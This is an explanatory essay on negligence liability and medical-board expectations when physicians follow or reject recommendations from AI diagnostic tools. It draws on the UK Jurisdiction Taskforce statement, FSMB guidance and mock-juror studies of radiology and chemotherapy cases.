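Sir Geoffrey Vos, the head of civil justice in England and Wales, chairs the UK Jurisdiction Taskforce, which the Ministry of Justice supports. The taskforce consulted on a draft statement in January and February 2026 and published the final version on 7 July, according to Fountain Court's *Jacob Turner co-authors UK Jurisdiction Taskforce Legal Statement on AI Harms* (2026). The statement isn't law, but a judge hearing a medical AI case would probably read it, because English judges have adopted the taskforce's earlier statements on cryptoassets and smart contracts (Legal IT Insider, *AI liability clarified?*).

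The taskforce concludes that existing English law can deal with harm from AI without a special liability regime. Mishcon de Reya's *AI and liability* (2026) finds little change in the position since the draft, though the final text covers certain duties that an organisation can't delegate in more detail. Clyde & Co expect the *Bolam* test to remain central to clinical negligence. Courts will need expert evidence about what a reasonable professional would have done, and the answer will be "profession-specific, task-specific, and situation-specific".

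Under the statement, a professional who doesn't sufficiently understand an AI tool may find it harder to show that she used it with reasonable care. For an opaque model, a workable reading of "understand" is that she should know what the tool predicts, how often it is wrong and which patients it handles badly. If she also had to follow the calculation, no physician could safely use a large neural network. The taskforce clearly doesn't intend that, since it also thinks that failing to use AI can be negligent. Clyde & Co advise hospitals to train staff before they deploy a tool, which would be pointless if staff had to trace the model's arithmetic to understand it.

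The taskforce's example of negligent failure to use AI is a radiologist who doesn't use a system that is extremely effective at identifying tumours. Browne Jacobson's *Why professionals who ignore AI risk a negligence claim* adds that the system could have been obtained at a reasonable cost. Most hospital radiologists don't buy their own software, so the complaint would often be better directed at the hospital. A radiologist who has the system but doesn't use it is easier to blame, but she too could defend herself if a responsible and logical body of radiologists still worked without it. That defence will weaken as more radiologists adopt such systems, because the standard of reasonable care changes with professional practice.

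The statement is clearest about hospitals. An NHS trust that deploys an AI diagnostic tool still owes the patient its own duty of care, and is unlikely to escape liability by arguing that the tool was defective. It is also liable for employees who use AI negligently. The woman with sepsis could therefore sue the trust without first working out how to divide blame between the physician and the vendor. The trust could afterwards try to recover money from the vendor under its contract or the Civil Liability (Contribution) Act 1978.

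### What medical boards expect

In April 2024, the Federation of State Medical Boards in the United States adopted *Navigating the Responsible and Ethical Incorporation of Artificial Intelligence into Clinical Practice*, guidance for its members that treats the physician as ultimately responsible for her use of AI. The guidance doesn't bind the boards, but a commentary on JD Supra advises providers to take it seriously because representatives of nine boards sat on the committee that wrote it.

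The Federation of State Medical Boards expects a physician who follows an AI recommendation to be ready to explain why. Following one without a rationale "may not be within the standard of care", even if the outcome is good. If she departs from the recommendation, she should document her reasons and be prepared to defend them. The record must show how she used the output, so she can't act as if she had never seen it.

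This guidance is stricter than negligence law in one way, because courts compensate patients only for harm. If a physician accepts 200 treatment recommendations without reading them and all of them happen to be right, none of her patients has a claim. A board that followed the guidance could still discipline her, with good reason, because she would have accepted a wrong recommendation just as readily.

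The FSMB also advises boards not to disallow opaque models outright, because they may benefit patients greatly. A physician doesn't have to explain step by step how such a model reached its recommendation, but she should offer "a reasonable interpretation" of how it did so and explain why following or ignoring the recommendation met the standard of care.

A physician can usually explain why she followed or rejected the model by citing the patient's findings and the model's track record. It is harder to justify requiring her to explain why the model produced its output, because she will often have to guess. She may assume, as with a heat map, that the model responded to whatever she noticed herself. A board that insists on such an explanation could reward the physician who tells the most plausible story. It would learn more by asking what she knew about the tool's purpose, error rates and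 limits, and accepting "I don't know" about the rest.

The FSMB's guidance on rejecting a recommendation is also rather narrow. It says a physician's reason should generally be that following the recommendation would not uphold the standard of care, but several treatments may meet that standard. If Mary's doctor departs from the system's ranking because Mary prefers hormonal treatment, the doctor needn't claim that surgery would have been substandard. The word "generally" allows for this, and the guidance stresses shared decision-making elsewhere.

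The FSMB thinks boards should look more closely when a tool does something closer to practising medicine. They would give little scrutiny to software that schedules appointments but a lot to software that recommends chemotherapy. Boards also discipline physicians for inadequate records, which were the basis for 6% of disciplinary actions from 2015 to 2019, before most physicians had any AI to document.

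The AMA has objected that the FSMB's principles would put all the liability on physicians. Under the guidance, though, hospitals and insurers that select a tool should train physicians to use it, give them reports on its performance and review the tool regularly. Developers should design tools that boards can audit to judge whether a physician who relied on one departed from the standard of care. But boards license physicians, not hospitals, insurers or developers, so they can enforce only the physicians' responsibilities.

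On 12 November 2026 the AMA and FSMB released the proceedings of a joint forum on accountability for AI in medicine. *AMA and FSMB Release Proceedings on Accountability and Responsibility for AI* (cfelixcpa, 2026) reproduces an announcement that lists their priorities as modernising oversight, addressing liability and preparing the workforce. The proceedings don't bind boards or courts. New guidance may follow, since KFF reports that the FSMB convened a workgroup in October to begin drafting recommendations for boards on clinical AI tools.

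Few disciplinary cases are available to compare with the guidance. Holland & Knight's *The AI Doctor Will See You Now* (2026) describes a complaint by Pennsylvania's State Board of Medicine in May 2026 as the first of its kind. The complaint arose from an AI chatbot, so it is little evidence of how a board would treat a physician who followed or rejected a diagnostic model.

### How mock jurors judge accepted and rejected advice

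Some legal scholars expected American juries to punish physicians who followed unusual advice from AI, because malpractice law favours standard care. In March 2020 Tobia and colleagues tested this with an online sample of US adults, 1,356 of whom remained in the analysis. Each participant read about a woman with ovarian cancer whose hospital routinely used an AI system to recommend chemotherapy doses. The system recommended either the standard 900 mg or a nonstandard 4,500 mg, and the physician accepted or rejected the advice. The patient was harmed in every version. Participants then rated from 1 to 7 whether a reasonable physician could have made the same decision.

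Tacconelli and colleagues repeated the experiment with US and German adults in 2023, and with German physicians in 2023 and 2024. They included physicians because German courts usually appoint independent medical experts, whose opinions are often decisive. Higher averages mean participants found the decision more reasonable.

| Physician's decision | US adults, 2020 | US adults, 2023 | German adults | German physicians |
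|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed advice to give the standard dose | 5.77 | 5.45 | 5.24 | 6.03 |
| Followed advice to give a nonstandard dose | 5.09 | 5.16 | 4.80 | 6.07 |
| Gave the standard dose against the advice | 4.55 | 5.03 | 4.94 | 5.79 |
| Gave a nonstandard dose against the advice | 3.87 | 4.74 | 4.73 | 5.31 |

(The published text prints the German physicians' 6.07 as 60.07, an evident slip on a seven-point scale.)

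The results did not support the scholars' prediction. A physician who rejected unusual advice and gave the ordinary dose gained no clear protection, and in the 2020 study, participants rated her slightly lower than one who gave five times the ordinary dose because the software recommended it. Both papers conclude that people give credit for standard care and for following the AI. The German physicians' ratings fit that conclusion less well, since they rated following nonstandard advice as highly as following standard advice.

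The effect also seems to have shrunk. Among US adults in 2020, a physician who followed standard advice scored 1.90 points higher than one who rejected it. In 2023 the gap was 0.71 points. Public attitudes may have changed, or the two samples may have differed in other ways. Tacconelli and colleagues correctly emphasise that the pattern held, but the size of the gap also matters to a physician deciding how much legal protection she gets from following advice.

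In a trial published in *NEJM AI* on 22 May 2025, Bernstein and colleagues studied a more common situation, in which a radiologist misses something on a scan. The 1,334 participants, all US adults, considered two lawsuits. In one, a radiologist missed bleeding in a stroke patient's brain. In the other, a radiologist missed an abnormality in the chest, which delayed treatment, and the patient died. According to Brown University's *Use of AI complicates legal liabilities for radiologists, study finds* (2025), the researchers randomly assigned participants to one of five conditions. The control condition did not involve AI. In the others, the AI either missed the abnormality too or found it, and some participants also learned how often the AI was wrong.

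When the AI had found an abnormality that the radiologist missed, 72.9% of participants sided with the plaintiff in the brain bleed case and 78.7% in the chest abnormality case. Participants judged the radiologist less harshly when the AI had missed the abnormality too. A radiologist who contradicted a correct AI could also be judged more harshly than one who made the same mistake without AI. Participants who were told the AI's error rates judged the radiologist less harshly, according to AuntMinnie's *If AI finds an abnormality that a radiologist misses, who's at fault?*.

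Error rates matter when jurors judge a radiologist who dismissed an AI's flag. Suppose a program reads 1,000 brain scans, of which 20 show bleeding. It flags 18 of those, along with 49 of the 980 scans without bleeding, so only 18 of its 67 flags, or 27%, are right. A juror who hears only that "the AI found the bleed" may imagine that the radiologist ignored a near certainty, but one who knows that almost three in four flags are false can see why a careful radiologist dismisses many of them. Bernstein told AJMC (2026) that people are prone to overestimate AI's accuracy. The defence can correct that impression only if someone has measured the program's error rate, preferably at the radiologist's own hospital.

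In March 2026 Bernstein's team published another study, *Radiologist-AI workflow can be modified to reduce the risk of medical malpractice*, in *Nature Health*. Its 282 participants read about a 50-year-old whose CT scan showed a brain bleed that the AI flagged but the radiologist missed. The patient then received a clot-dissolving drug, which worsened the bleeding and caused irreversible injury (AJMC, *AI Double Reads May Reduce Radiologist Malpractice Liability*, 2026). Depending on the version of the case, the radiologist read the scan either once, after seeing the AI's result, or twice, first without the AI and then with it. Nearly 75% of participants found that he had breached his duty when he read the scan once, compared with 53% when he read it twice.

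In both scenarios, the radiologist missed the bleed and the patient suffered the same injury, so participants were judging how he had worked. A negligence test can sensibly consider that, and a first reading without AI gives him a view of his own to defend. But more than half of participants still found against him. Research is mixed on whether making a judgment before seeing the AI's leads to more correct diagnoses, so a hospital that adopted double reading could reduce its radiologists' legal risk without helping patients much.

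### Pressure to defer and to order more tests

If jurors blame physicians more for rejecting a correct output than for following a wrong one, a physician who wants to avoid lawsuits has a reason to follow outputs she doubts. Suppose that the possible harm is the same either way, and that she would lose 50% of lawsuits over following a wrong output and 75% over rejecting a correct one. If she thinks the output has a 55% chance of being wrong, following it carries a 27.5% risk of harm for which a jury would blame her (0.55 × 0.50), while rejecting it carries a risk of about 34% (0.45 × 0.75). Following the output is legally safer even though she thinks it is probably wrong, and it stays safer until she is 60% sure the output is wrong. These figures are invented, and the experiments don't supply real ones, but any such difference in blame pushes in the same direction.

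Tacconelli and colleagues similarly write that a physician should overrule standard-care advice only if she firmly believes that another treatment would be significantly better. Tobia's team add the qualification that a physician's legal risk also depends on how likely the patient is to come to harm. A physician who is very confident that the advice is dangerous should reject it for legal as well as medical reasons.

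Some physicians told Mansi and Riedl that they would avoid liability by disregarding a tool that disagreed with them. The mock-jury results suggest that disregarding the tool may carry more legal risk than following it, at least when the hospital uses the tool routinely. Policies like the AMA's proposed protection for physicians who decline a recommendation would reduce the pressure to defer.

Radiologists can also protect themselves by ordering another test whenever the AI disagrees with them. In the example of 1,000 brain scans, suppose a radiologist would confidently dismiss 45 of the 49 false flags. If she orders a second scan for each of those 45 instead, 45 patients have an unnecessary scan. Some of them may be having a stroke caused by a clot, and waiting for the second scan delays a drug that works best when given early. These patients are unlikely to sue over the delay, because nobody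 will tell them it was avoidable.

Fear of lawsuits was already common before these studies. *Radiologist burnout* cites a survey in which more than 52% of breast-imaging specialists named this fear as a source of stress, and notes that some institutions keep AI findings permanently with the images. A lawyer can see every flag a radiologist dismissed. Double reading is a cheaper protection than a second scan, but it takes more time. Bernstein acknowledged this in an interview with AJMC (2026) and left each practice to decide whether the protection is worth the extra time.

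A hospital could avoid the problem of dismissed flags by not buying the software. The chemotherapy experiments don't support that choice, because every physician in them had the AI's advice. In England, the taskforce's statement would make it risky to go without software that was very effective and affordable.

### How far the vignettes predict verdicts

Participants in these studies read a short description alone and answered questions online. Real jurors hear witnesses for days, watch lawyers cross-examine them, receive instructions from a judge and argue with one another. An expert who explains why radiologists dismiss many AI flags might have more influence than a sentence giving the error rate, and an expert testifying for the patient might cancel out that influence.

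Tobia's team excluded 693 of the 2,060 people who completed its study because they failed comprehension checks. The results held when the team included them. Still, if a third of participants misunderstood a brief scenario, jurors may have at least as much trouble with a real case involving sensitivity, false alarms and two experts who disagree.

The chemotherapy studies also measured average ratings of reasonableness, which don't translate directly into verdicts. A fall from 5.45 to 4.74 could change many verdicts or very few, depending on how many jurors are near their threshold for finding the physician liable. Participants in both studies read about the same patient and were told to assume that the treatment decision had caused the harm or that harm had followed from it. In a real sepsis case, the lawyers might spend most of the trial on causation.

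Most American malpractice cases settle before a jury hears them. Tobia and colleagues reasonably argue that jurors' attitudes can affect settlements too, because lawyers negotiate based on the verdict they expect. In England, a judge without a jury decides almost every clinical negligence case, using expert evidence and the *Bolam* test. An English physician therefore can't infer from the American figures that rejecting a model is riskier than following it.
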